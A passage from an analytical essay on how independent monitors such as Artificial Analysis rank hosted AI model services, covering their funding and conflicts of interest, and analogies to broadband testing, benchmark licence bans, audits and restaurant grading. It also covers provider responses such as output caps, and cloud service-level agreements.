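Artificial Analysis gives away its main charts and sells further data and advice. Its Pro plan costs about $5,000 a year per seat ($417 a month, billed yearly) and adds data exports, an API and industry reports. Larger organisations negotiate a price for forecasts, workshops and custom benchmarking. At $1 per million tokens, the input alone for one round of the accuracy index's long-document test costs about $6,400, more than a Pro seat brings in over a year. Subscriptions could still cover the cost of testing if enough readers bought them.

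The company also works for the businesses it measures. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said its main customers are enterprises choosing AI products and AI companies that want private tests of what they have built. "No one pays to be on the website," he said. Under the company's written policy, providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing.

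That policy rules out the crudest deals, but a client can still buy help with a product that the monitor will later rank. In a brochure for its subscriptions, Artificial Analysis (2025) offered "AI Launch Support", which included performance metrics, "brand assets" and "independent validation". On its enterprise page, the company still invites model labs to ask about private benchmarking and launch support. Validation can be independent when the client pays for it, as in many audits of company accounts, but buyers of the AI service then need to know who paid.

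The temptation depends on how much of the monitor's revenue a client provides. Suppose a client will leave unless it gets a better result. Giving in pays only if

*f* > *q* × *L*

where *f* is the client's share of revenue, *q* is the chance that someone finds out, and *L* is the share of revenue the monitor would then lose. If the client provides 5% of revenue and exposure would cost the monitor half of its income, giving in pays only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. For a client that provides 30%, it pays at anything below 60%. The published policy gives no breakdown of revenue, so readers can't do this calculation for Artificial Analysis.

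Other AI rankings may depend more heavily on the companies they rank. Design Arena, which has about 5.3 million users and ten employees, gets most of its revenue from a small number of businesses, according to Sacra's profile *Design Arena*. The leading AI labs pay it for private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has more money in reserve. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). At that valuation, its investors will expect a great deal of revenue, and the labs are obvious customers.

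Private testing can distort a public ranking even if the monitor never alters a score. Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena were the extreme case, but The Decoder reported that Google tested 10 and Amazon 7 between January and March 2025. If picking the highest-scoring variant gained Meta about 10 points through luck alone, it would have gained Google about 8 and Amazon about 7, so most of the advantage comes from the first few attempts. Luck matters less in continuous monitoring because the next week's measurements replace a lucky result. But a provider that used private tests to tune its service for the monitor's workload would keep the benefit.

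Providers also give Artificial Analysis credits and keys for benchmarking, which it uses alongside its anonymous accounts. This makes it cheaper to test the providers that offer free credits, though the credits aren't a reward for good results.

Artificial Analysis lists eight backers, several of whom have interests in the market it measures. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who funded its seed round, joined Meta in 2025, and Charlie Songhurst joined Meta's board that year. Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Guillermo Rauch founded Vercel and Clem Delangue co-founded Hugging Face, and both companies route requests to other providers. Artificial Analysis doesn't list the backers' stakes, and a small investor rarely has much say in how a company measures anything. Still, it grades copies of models from both Meta and OpenAI, and it could easily disclose these ties beside the results.

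Some of the company's press coverage comes from its backers too. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, conducted the Latent Space interview and is on the list of investors. Andrew Ng is also an investor, which his newsletter disclosed in its article about the company's index, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

Nobody has publicly shown that a payment or an investor changed one of Artificial Analysis' results. Providers also have less power over the company than the Gujarat factories had over their auditors, because they can't replace it with a monitor they like better. It can measure any service sold to the public, whether or not the provider is a client.

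### What convinces buyers and what convinces providers

Buyers worry that a monitor's results favor someone or are only noise. The monitor can ease these worries by buying the service as an ordinary customer would, publishing its method and margins of error, and releasing the raw data. Providers mostly worry about losing a comparison unfairly, so they want the same rules for their rivals, notice before the method changes, and a way to dispute results.

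Published scoring rules can explain otherwise puzzling results. Epoch AI, a research group that benchmarks models, found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would get 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the scoring gave no points for those answers. A reader who saw only the 15% might have attributed it entirely to a lack of knowledge. Epoch AI links to the code for most of the outside benchmarks it reports, and plans to identify the exact version of the code behind each of its own runs.

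The FCC's programme and Artificial Analysis meet different parts of the list:

| | FCC's broadband programme | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | No, providers knew the volunteers | Yes, at least as a check |
| Published method | Yes, but the test code didn't stay open | Yes, but not the amount of load |
| Margins of error | A minimum number of homes per plan | 95% intervals for accuracy, none defined for speed |
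| Raw data | Free, about three months late | Summary charts free, exports for subscribers |
| Equal rules | Same outside test servers for every provider | Same terms for every provider |
| Changes of method | Discussed at open monthly meetings | Dated version history, no promised notice |
| Disputes | Monthly meetings and technical working groups | An invitation to get in touch, no formal appeal |

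Burger and colleagues explain that the FCC released its database queries and analysis scripts along with the data, so researchers could repeat most of the calculations. The source code of the tests was public in the early years but not later, and the programme's metrics didn't follow published technical standards. After that, researchers could still check how the FCC averaged its speeds, but not exactly how the devices in people's homes had measured them.

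For its accuracy index, Artificial Analysis publishes the details a provider needs to rebuild the reference deployment, including the chips, the serving software and its launch settings. The GLM-5.3 reference, for example, ran on eight Nvidia B200 chips. But if an endpoint has several runs of a test on the same day, the company uses the one with the fewest failed tasks. A provider that complained and got a second run that day could therefore lower its failure count but not raise it. The rule is sensible for discarding a run that the monitor spoiled, but it's fair only if every provider can get a second run.

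Smaller monitors do well on some of these points. Providers can run Moonshot's verifier themselves, so a provider that disagrees with a result can repeat the test. OpenRouter tells providers which error codes count against them. Pulsetic's uptime percentages are the least convincing, because readers have to guess how the company calculates them.

Some measures that reassure providers make a monitor less useful to buyers. If a monitor announces new prompts a month ahead, every provider has a month to tune for them. A provider investigating a bad result would like the exact time and account of each failed request, but those details would reveal which anonymous account the monitor uses. The monitor could release them after it has retired the account and the prompts. A monitor can also defer too much to providers' objections, as the FCC did when it left gigabit plans out of its last report because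 providers doubted the measuring device.

Buyers and providers share at least one interest, which is preventing cheating on the tests. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no lab had objected to secret tests, because each wanted to be sure that its rivals couldn't cheat.

### The right to publish a test

A monitor also needs permission to publish what it finds. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, tested several databases with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill and published the results, in which Oracle's database was very slow. According to DeWitt's account in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, phoned the chair of DeWitt's department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. The university refused. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* adds that Michael Stonebraker, a creator of the rival database Ingres,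 also called DeWitt to complain, though the two stayed friends.

Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmarks to its licence, and most other database companies copied it. DeWitt told Dyck that IBM was an exception. A comparison that doesn't name the databases it tested is nearly useless to a buyer. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), such bans, known as "DeWitt clauses", are a main reason why many published comparisons leave the names out.

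Moran (2003) argued the vendors' side as devil's advocate in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*. That side has some merit, because a tester who chooses a database's many settings badly can make a good product look slow, especially if the tester works for a competitor. But requiring testers to publish their settings would address most of this problem without hiding accurate results along with bad ones.

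Databricks dropped its own clause in 2021, and Snowflake, a competitor, soon made a similar change. The large cloud companies, which also sell access to AI models, now allow benchmarks on conditions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a customer test its services and publish the results under its *Service Terms*, last updated in May 2026. The customer must give readers and Amazon everything they need to repeat the test. Amazon may also benchmark the customer's own products, even if the customer's terms forbid it.

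Google Cloud's terms from December 2025, since replaced, set similar conditions and added two more. A customer could run tests itself but couldn't let a third party do so, and it needed Google's consent to run them on behalf of another very large cloud company. A monitor could therefore test Google's service with its own account, but a consultant couldn't use a client's account to do so. A monitor hired by Amazon to test Google would also have needed Google's consent, so its right to test could depend on who was paying.

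The duty to make tests repeatable could also cause trouble for AI monitors. Read strictly, Amazon's or Google's terms might require a monitor to publish all its prompts and how many requests it sends at once. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the number of requests, and publishing all the prompts would help providers recognise them. Amazon's terms also require registration details to be accurate and not misleading. Signing up from an unfamiliar email domain is probably fine, but inventing a company might not be. Providers that submit endpoints to Artificial Analysis accept its use of independent accounts, so it should be free to use them with those providers. Smaller monitors without such agreements run more risk.

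Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product. An older version of the clause also bars reverse engineering and helping others to break these rules. None of these rules bans benchmarks, and timing a reply is plainly not reverse engineering. A provider could argue that studying a model's log probabilities comes closer, though a monitor that only checks whether a model has changed isn't trying to copy it.

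Even an outright ban may not be enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or benchmark results without its permission. The court objected mainly to wording that suggested a public rule was behind the ban, so the decision didn't void every DeWitt clause. But a provider can stop a monitor without going to court by closing its account.

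### Who checks the monitor

Arcep, the French telecommunications regulator, wrote a code of conduct for companies that test internet speed after consulting testers, internet providers, consumer groups and academics. The *2018 Code of conduct on internet quality of service* (2018) lists 33 details of their tests and published results for testers to disclose, but sets a minimum standard for only six. For example, a speed test has to last more than seven seconds or download more than 100 megabytes, and a latency test needs at least ten samples. Tests of web browsing can't use the internet providers' own websites, which *Boardwatch* and Keynote used in 1997.

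The French code lets testers choose different methods as long as they disclose what they did. A publication that compares providers must mention differences that could favour one of them, such as running 80% of one company's tests on a server inside its own network. It must also give the number of tests behind each figure. Under similar rules, Artificial Analysis would have to publish how many requests it makes in each run and how many it sends at once, since the code asks for the number of simultaneous connections.

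The code has no legal force. A testing company that wants to follow it publishes a standard sentence saying it "refers to" the code, and no inspector has to confirm the claim. The declaration still has some value, because critics can compare the company's promises with what it does.

Accreditation goes further. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has accredited price-comparison sites for phone, broadband and television services after an independent audit. The auditor checks whether a site's information is accessible, accurate, transparent, comprehensive and up to date, and a site that passes can display Ofcom's logo. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has run a similar voluntary scheme called the Confidence Code.

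In 2014, campaigners showed that several large sites, including some accredited under Ofgem's scheme, by default hid tariffs that earned them no commission. Customers had to choose to see the whole market. Ofgem tightened the code the following year. The prices on display could all have been correct, so an accreditor that checked only the accuracy of an AI monitor's figures could miss the same problem. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis' main chart highlighted 14 models by default, and co-founder George Cameron told Latent Space that staff had picked them by hand. Users could change the selection, but he thought some didn't know this. The company also lists endpoints at its sole discretion. An accreditor would need to ask how the company chooses what people see first.

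No scheme like Ofcom's seems to exist for monitors of hosted AI services. The nearest substitute is a second monitor. Two companies that measure the same endpoint can expose each other's mistakes, but only if they define speed or availability the same way, which they rarely do.

### Checking as a ritual

Someone would also have to check the accreditor. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, examined what happens when checks pile up like this. Starting in the 1980s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power thought much of this auditing produced comfort rather than knowledge.

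Power argues that because auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, they tend to check its internal systems of control, such as whether a hospital has a complaints procedure and keeps records of using it. To pass, the organisation has to create records that an auditor can inspect, whether or not they reflect the quality of its work. Power described two ways this goes wrong. In "decoupling", a few specialists satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", the organisation reshapes its work around what the auditors look for. Since outsiders can't easily judge the quality of an audit either, a scandal usually leads to demands for more auditing instead of doubts about whether auditing works.

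Both failures could occur in AI monitoring. A provider might reserve fast machines for the monitor's account, which would be decoupling, or neglect long documents because a ranking used short prompts, which would be colonisation. Hill-Smith raised a version of the second problem in the Latent Space interview. Once a test gets attention, he said, labs aim for it, and their scores can rise without a matching improvement in general ability. The only remedy he saw was to keep building new tests.

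The best reply to Power is that a monitor of hosted services can measure the service directly, by sending a request and timing the reply, instead of relying on the provider's paperwork. Other people can challenge the result by sending their own requests. The Gujarat experiment is also evidence that even a corrupted system of checks can be repaired. The old audits there looked like a ritual, with reading after reading just inside the limit, but better incentives led to more truthful reports and less pollution from the factories.

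An empty check tends to pass nearly everyone, which offers a rough way to recognise one. Artificial Analysis' accuracy index doesn't look like an empty check, because nearly a quarter of the endpoints fell below the reference. Providers can fail it, though wide variation in the scores doesn't prove that they are right.

Power's warning applies better to a future accreditor of AI monitors. It would be tempted to check only for a written conflict-of-interest policy and a dated version history, which are quick to inspect, instead of rerunning any tests. It would learn more by picking 20 published results at random and rerunning those tests from its own accounts. If the monitor had badly misreported one result in ten, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the misreported results.

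## How providers respond to being ranked

American law schools are a well-documented case of organisations that changed because someone ranked them. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks them every year by a score it calculates from a formula. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and professors about how the ranking had affected their work. "Reactivity" means changing one's behaviour because someone is measuring it.

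Espeland and Sauder name two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. When they wrote, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of academics, lawyers and judges. Few knew much about most of the schools, so they relied on reputations that earlier rankings had helped to create. A school that slipped a few places by chance could also attract weaker applicants, whose test scores then lowered its next rank. The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into numbers on a single scale. This makes tiny differences look important, because one school has to be 25th and another 26th, and it hides whatever the formula leaves out.

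Schools moved money towards things the formula counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Careers staff spent more time tracing graduates to record that they had jobs. Some schools gamed the formula outright, for example by moving low-scoring students into part-time programmes that it didn't count.

The self-fulfilling mechanism should be weaker for hosted AI services, because a monitor times replies instead of asking rival providers for their opinions. Popularity can also slow an endpoint by making its machines busier, although the provider can use the extra revenue to buy more machines, so the slowdown may not last. Commensuration applies almost unchanged. For example, an endpoint with an accuracy index of 98 appears above one with 97, even though the margin of error is about four points.

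### Broadband speeds after 2011

In the FCC's broadband programme, measured peak-hour speeds rose from 87% of advertised speeds in the August 2011 report to 96% in the July 2012 report, according to FCC figures repeated in Stop the Cap!'s *Latest FCC Report on Broadband Speeds* (2012). About two thirds of the shortfall disappeared in the 13 months between the tests of March 2011 and those of April 2012. Burger and colleagues give figures across all providers of 82% for the 2011 analysis, 87% for the July 2012 report and 96–97% for 2013, which seem to be one report late. Their 82% matches the 2011 result for DSL (broadband over telephone lines) alone.

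A provider can raise this ratio by improving its network, advertising a lower speed, or over-provisioning, which means setting a line's speed limit above the advertised figure. The FCC concluded that better networks explained most of the rise, in a passage quoted by Broadband Traffic Management (2012). Its other figures also suggest that providers didn't simply advertise lower speeds, since the average plan went from 11.1 to 14.3 megabits per second between the two reports. Multiplying by the ratios gives delivered speeds of roughly 9.7 and 13.7, an increase of about 42%. Part of that increase came from customers who bought faster plans. Customers who switched from DSL to a better-scoring technology would also have raised the national ratio without any network improving.

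Over-provisioning is harder to distinguish from a better network, because the line has to be capable of the extra speed. Customers also benefit from it. But a line set to 120% of the advertised speed can lose a sixth of its speed every evening and still score 100%.

The programme had no control group, as it measured most of the large providers from the start, and broadband technology was improving anyway. The first report already found speeds much closer to those advertised than in data from early 2009, although the FCC had not yet published any results for providers to react to. SamKnows' *Measuring Broadband America Retrospective* presents this as a sign that providers immediately improved their service, but it is equally consistent with a trend that would have continued without the programme.

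### Cablevision's year

The strongest evidence that the reports changed anything comes from Cablevision. In March 2011, customers on its 15-megabit plan were getting about half the advertised speed at peak hours, while the average at all other companies was 89%. By October they were getting over 90%, according to an FCC statement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Broadband Speed*. In the July 2012 report Cablevision moved from last place to first, at about 120%. The upgrades cost about a fifth of the company's cable investment for 2011, according to Next TV's *Cablevision Spends $140 Million on Network to Blow Doors Off FCC Test*. Some of that work probably began before the August 2011 report, since tests two months later already showed a large improvement.

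Cablevision alone may explain much of the national rise. If the average was 87% with Cablevision and 89% without it, the company had a weight of about 5%. Its 70-point rise would then have added 3.6 points to the national average, or 40% of the nine-point increase. Because the published figures are rounded, that share could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. The other companies would have gone from 89% to about 95%, a sizable gain but one that could have happened without a ranking.

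Some of the pressure on Cablevision came from a competitor, Verizon, which ran advertisements saying that the FCC had found Cablevision delivering 59% or less of its advertised speed at peak hours. Cablevision sued, arguing that newer tests had made the FCC's August 2011 report obsolete (Fox Business, *Cablevision Sues Verizon Over Internet Speed Claims*). After the companies settled, Cablevision advertised its own FCC results, and Verizon complained that those advertisements were misleading (Next TV, *Cablevision, Verizon Still Bickering Over Broadband Claims*). Cablevision issued a press release about its score on the day the July 2012 report came out (Cablevision, 2012).

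Few households read a regulator's report, but Verizon had a good reason to advertise the worst result in it to them, and not the newer tests. AI accuracy scores can also go out of date within weeks, so rivals may quote a provider's old score for months after it fixes a fault.

Walter Johnson, who helped to design the programme at the FCC, has a theory that providers were responding to one another rather than to customers. He told SamKnows that they could see each other's results for the first time, and that the worst of them realised "they were just doing lousy engineering".

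Providers also knew in advance which weeks the annual report would cover. SamKnows acknowledges that performance rises before the September and October reporting period, because providers schedule their upgrades to finish by then. It maintains that the gains last, and that its devices, which test all year, would detect a provider boosting its network only for the report. SamKnows sells measurement programmes to regulators, so it has an interest in saying that they bring lasting improvement. The FCC's raw data cover the whole year, so the claim can be checked. Even if the gains last, the deadline may only have made some upgrades happen a few months earlier.

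### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County comes closer to an experiment. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but from January 1998 they also gave each one a card with a letter grade. Cities in the county could require restaurants to display the card in the window, and different cities adopted the rule at different times, apparently because of bureaucratic delays. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses these differences in timing to compare restaurants that had to display a card with others that didn't yet.

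Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. More lenient inspectors could also have raised the scores, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the cards had cut them by 20%.

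That last number became famous, but it probably doesn't hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reproduced it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), then added many more years of data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards arrived, so admissions there were already falling from an unusual peak. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

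Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still clearly fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California wasn't significant, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether one county's cards could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once. The critics have the better argument, because counties that shared the outbreak are the fairer comparison, but they didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

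So the cards probably changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but nobody has shown that they made the food safer. Similarly, if every provider's accuracy index rose next year, the providers might be serving their models better, or they might have tuned their systems to three known tests. A monitor could find out only by running other tests that the providers hadn't prepared for.

### Speed records as advertising

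AI providers' most visible early response to being ranked was to compete on speed. In 2024 the chip start-ups Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which sell access to models running on their own hardware, took turns announcing record speeds and cited Artificial Analysis' measurements as proof. Cerebras opened its service that August at 450 tokens per second for the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. In October, after improving its software, it announced 2,100 tokens per second on the same chips.

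This was useful to customers who wanted fast replies, and it gave little-known start-ups a figure that buyers could trust more than the start-ups' own. Monitors also benefit from the publicity. Artificial Analysis's brochure, which offered "brand assets" to companies launching AI products, also lists organisations that have publicly cited the firm. But a company writing a press release can pick the model, prompt length and week that gave its best result. Buyers can learn little about a company's other models from a record for one, and nothing about whether the fast copy of that model answers as well as a slower one.

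### Why ranking on price and speed rewards cutting accuracy

Suppose two providers sell the same model and buyers can see only the price of a task. Serving a task faithfully costs $0.12, and both providers add $0.03 and charge $0.15. Of every 1,000 tasks, each gets 500 and earns $15. One provider then caps the length of replies. This lowers its cost to $0.08 and its price to $0.11, but it now solves 56% of tasks instead of 80%. Assume that buyers divide their tasks in proportion to 1/price², as OpenRouter's default rule does with token prices. The provider's profit per 1,000 tasks then depends on what its rival does:

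| | Rival stays faithful | Rival caps replies |
|---|---|---|
| Stay faithful | $15.00 | $10.50 |
| Cap replies | $19.50 | $15.00 |

Capping earns more in both columns, so both providers will do it. They then earn $15 each, as before, while buyers pay 27% less for a service that solves 30% fewer tasks. Ranking by time per task also rewards capping, because shorter replies finish sooner. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its accuracy index in August, the lowest-scoring endpoints for two models produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference, which would have helped them in a ranking by cost per task.

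Now suppose that buyers can see accuracy too, and divide their tasks by the price of a *solved* task. That is $0.15 / 0.80 = $0.188 at the faithful provider and $0.11 / 0.56 = $0.196 at the one with the cap. If the rival stays faithful, the provider's options look like this:

| What the provider does | Accuracy, compared with a faithful copy | Profit if buyers see only price | Profit if buyers see price per solved task |
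|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Caps replies | 70% | $19.50 | $14.30 |
| Quantizes carefully, for the same saving | 98% | $19.50 | $19.20 |

Providers no longer profit from the cap, but they still profit from careful quantization. This is a good outcome because buyers get nearly the same answers for less money. An honest provider that serves 4-bit weights can also now show sceptical customers that its copy of the model works.

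The cap is no longer worthwhile once accuracy falls proportionally more than price, which in this example means below 73% of the original accuracy. A cap that kept 90% of the accuracy would still attract customers, and they would be right to choose it if wrong answers did them no further harm. Customers who had to spend more than $0.50 to find and correct each wrong answer would be better off with the faithful provider, so a single ranking can't suit both groups.

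Many buyers won't look at accuracy at all. Moonshot notes on its K2 Vendor Verifier page that users often put latency and cost first and may overlook differences in accuracy. In the example, the cap remains profitable until about 87% of tasks come from buyers who check accuracy, because the provider loses few of those buyers' tasks and gains many from everyone else. Severe cuts are much easier to deter. If the capped service kept only 12% of its accuracy, as the worst GLM-5.3 endpoint did on hard reasoning questions, the cap would stop being profitable once 24% of tasks came from buyers who check. Routers could make a large difference, since a router that included accuracy in its default rule would check on behalf of all its customers.

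Cut-offs encourage providers to score just high enough to pass. Artificial Analysis has a chart that shows only endpoints with an index of at least 90, so a provider at 89 gains a lot from two more points, while one at 98 can drop to 91 and still appear. Los Angeles restaurants faced a similar cut-off, needing 90 points for an A. The label "in line with the reference" has a less exact cut-off, but a provider can still give up two or three points of accuracy with little risk of losing the label.

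### What providers fixed after a gap became public

The clearest before-and-after case is from August 2025, when Artificial Analysis published the mathematics scores for gpt-oss-120b at different providers. Willison recorded the results on 15 August and again five days later:

| Provider | First results | By 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
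| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

Six other providers scored 93.3% both times. The exam has 30 questions, so Azure's typical score rose from 24 correct answers to 28. Amazon's fell by one, which may well be chance.

Lucas Pickup of Microsoft attributed Azure's result to servers running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so everyone who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft corrected this on all its servers within days of the chart's publication. This is better evidence than the broadband averages, because the company named the fault, fixed it quickly and the score then moved as expected. The explanation also suggests that Azure hadn't been cutting costs on purpose. Groq's improvement has no such public explanation.

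But publication didn't prompt every provider to act. Amazon hadn't explained its score when Willison wrote. Google Vertex was ten points behind the leaders in August 2025, and its endpoint for the same model was still far below the reference in autumn 2026. Large cloud companies may feel less pressure because many of their customers chose them for reasons unrelated to one model's accuracy.

Providers have also kept capping output despite bad publicity. Three months after exposing caps on GLM-5.2 in its first index, Artificial Analysis found that caps led to even worse results on the newer GLM-5.3. Providers save money on every long reply they cap, whereas Azure gained little by running old software.

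Some faults come from the software a provider uses rather than from the provider itself. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot used the K2 Vendor Verifier to test hosted copies of its model Kimi K2-0905. At Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together, 72% or 73% of the tool calls had the correct format. Moonshot also directly tested SGLang and vLLM, two free programs for serving models, which scored 73% and 76%. The similar scores suggest that the four companies were running the same software with the same weaknesses. Ranking the companies gives each a reason to look for the fault, but one repair to the shared program could help them all. According to Kimi, Moonshot works with the developers of these programs for that reason.

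The same test shows how a provider can raise a score without fixing the service. Moonshot advises providers to force the model's tool calls into the correct format, and a provider that does so can score 100% for format. Groq's copy scored 100%, but its decisions about *when* to call a tool had an F1 score of only 69.5% measured against Moonshot's own service, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable.

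### Leaving the ranking, or being removed from it

A provider that dislikes its score may try to leave the monitoring programme. Burger and colleagues report that some of the larger providers left the FCC's programme because they disliked how its reports represented their performance. Satellite providers appeared in the reports only from 2013 to 2018. The companies tested served well over 80% of the residential market according to the FCC's *2013 Measuring Broadband America* (2013), and "over 70%" according to the December 2021 report.

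The customers of those companies lost the most, because they could no longer compare what they paid for with what they got. People in rural areas, where satellite and small wireless companies are common, often had no measured provider to choose. Departures can also make the market look better than it is. If nine of ten equally large providers deliver 95% of advertised speed and the tenth delivers 60%, the average is 91.5%. When the tenth leaves, the average rises to 95%, although no connection has become faster.

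In theory, leaving should backfire, because customers will assume that a company that left did badly. Jin and Leslie's study of Los Angeles restaurants offers some support. They found that hygiene scores improved almost as much in cities where displaying the cards was still voluntary as in cities that required it. But restaurants in the voluntary cities may just have been preparing for a rule they expected. Customers also knew to look for a card in the window, whereas few people signing up for broadband would notice that a company was missing from an FCC report.

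Refusing to share data works badly against a monitor that can collect it without the provider's help. In November 2022 Yale Law School, then ranked first, announced that it would stop giving data to *U.S. News*, and many other schools followed. The magazine ranked them anyway from public information, though it also changed its formula. Similarly, an AI provider that closed a monitor's account wouldn't stop it from sending tests through a router.

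The monitor can also remove a provider from its results. CompactifAI, which had the lowest score in the first gpt-oss-120b results, was missing from the second chart, and Willison gives no reason. The company sells compressed versions of open-weight models, which it advertised as 4 to 12 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Removing it is defensible if the chart is meant to compare copies of the same model, but a buyer who saw only the later chart would not have known about CompactifAI's low score.

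When a monitor delists an honest provider, or suspends one for supposedly giving the monitor's requests special treatment, the loss depends on the provider's size. A start-up may rely on the ranking for most of its new customers, while a large cloud company can sell to its existing customers. Buyers also lose if the missing endpoint was cheap and accurate.

Endpoints also leave a ranking when nobody has done anything wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, models enter the accuracy index once enough providers serve them and leave when a newer version replaces them. GLM-5.2 left in November 2026, three months after the index results revealed output caps on it. A company still using that model has only an old score to consult, and its provider can keep the cap without getting another bad score.

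## From published numbers to contracts, regulators and courts

A poor monitoring result costs a provider money only if somebody acts on it. The mildest response is for customers to leave. Those who buy directly from one provider usually do so slowly, because they have to notice the problem, then find and test an alternative, whereas a router can move its customers' traffic within minutes. Service credits are a stronger response, followed by a legal right to pay less or end a contract, and then by lawsuits and fines. Stronger responses generally need better evidence, and few monitors' figures would be good enough to support them.

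### Automatic switching

In June 2026 OpenRouter still weighted its default choice of provider by the inverse square of price. By late November, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router instead estimated what a good response would cost at each provider. The estimate started from the "effective price", which reflected the provider's cache hit rate and its usual mix of input and output tokens. It also accounted for output speed, time to first token, rate limits, failures the provider caused, and whether tool calls came back in the correct format.

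Providers close to the best share most of the traffic, and the router picks one of them at random for each request. A provider with far more errors or rate limits than the others gets no traffic until it recovers. Other providers that have fallen behind keep a small share so the router can detect when they improve.

This rule is better for buyers than the old one, which rewarded a low list price even if the provider was slow or billed for more tokens. However, its only measure of quality is whether tool calls are correctly formatted. An endpoint that cuts replies off at 16,384 tokens can still format every tool call correctly, and the cap may even lower its effective price. If a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, and handles three input tokens for each output token, its average price is $1.75 per million tokens. If a cap halves the output, the average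 falls to $1.43, because the more expensive output tokens make up a smaller share of the total. Customers can partly protect themselves by setting a maximum reply length in the request, since OpenRouter then uses only providers that support replies that long.

Customers can also override the default and sort providers by price, speed or latency. The router then tries providers in that order, so the first one gets nearly all of these customers' requests. A customer can ask for the cheapest provider that exceeded 50 tokens per second on 90% of requests in the last five minutes, a target similar to the FCC's 80/80 speed. Providers that miss the target move to the end of the list but stay on it.

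All these figures come from the router's own traffic, so an outside monitor's ranking has no direct effect on which providers get requests. The old rule was simple enough for a provider to check with a calculator, but OpenRouter's description of the new default doesn't give the weights of the measures, so a provider that loses half its traffic can't work out from it why that happened.

### Service credits

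A service-level agreement entitles customers to a partial refund for downtime, as the contract defines it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026, promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most of the Gemini models it covers. If uptime is lower, the customer can claim 10% of the month's bill, rising to 25% for uptime below 99% and 50% for uptime below 95%. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error in each of at least five consecutive minutes.

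Suppose a customer spends $10,000 on Gemini in a 30-day month, sends requests at a steady rate and has these problems:

| Problem | Minutes affected | Minutes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Every request returns a server error | 150 | 150 |
| 8% of requests return a server error | 90 | 90 |
| 4% of requests return a server error | 300 | 0 |
| 40 separate outages of four minutes each | 160 | 0 |
| Every request hits a rate limit | 120 | 0 |

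Under the agreement, 240 of the month's 43,200 minutes were downtime, so uptime was 99.44% and the customer can claim $1,000. A monitor that counted every failed request, including rate limits, would report 98.96% availability, which would be worth $2,500 on Google's scale. The contract is more generous in one respect, because it counts all 90 minutes with 8% errors as downtime. But if the first outage had been half an hour shorter, the customer would have received nothing.

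The claim depends on Google's measurements, because the agreement defines downtime by the error rate on Google's servers. The customer has to request the credit within 30 days and supply log files that show when the downtime happened. A monitor's record can't replace those logs, because Google calculates uptime separately for each customer's project. Separate calculation avoids one problem with OpenAI's published averages, in which other customers' successful requests can hide an outage. The monitor is mainly useful here for telling customers when to check their own logs.

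The credit reduces future bills and can't exceed half the month's charge. It is also the customer's only remedy under the agreement for a missed target. If the outages cost the customer in the example $50,000 in sales, the $1,000 credit would cover 2% of the loss.

Google also promises a minimum speed to customers who reserve capacity, but only for three models from 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median speed must reach 60 tokens per second in 99% of the month's five-minute intervals. Google measures speed from the first token that isn't part of the model's reasoning. A model could therefore reason for a minute, write a 200-token answer in two seconds and meet the target, although the customer waited 62 seconds. A monitor that includes the wait would show slow service in a month when Google owed nothing.

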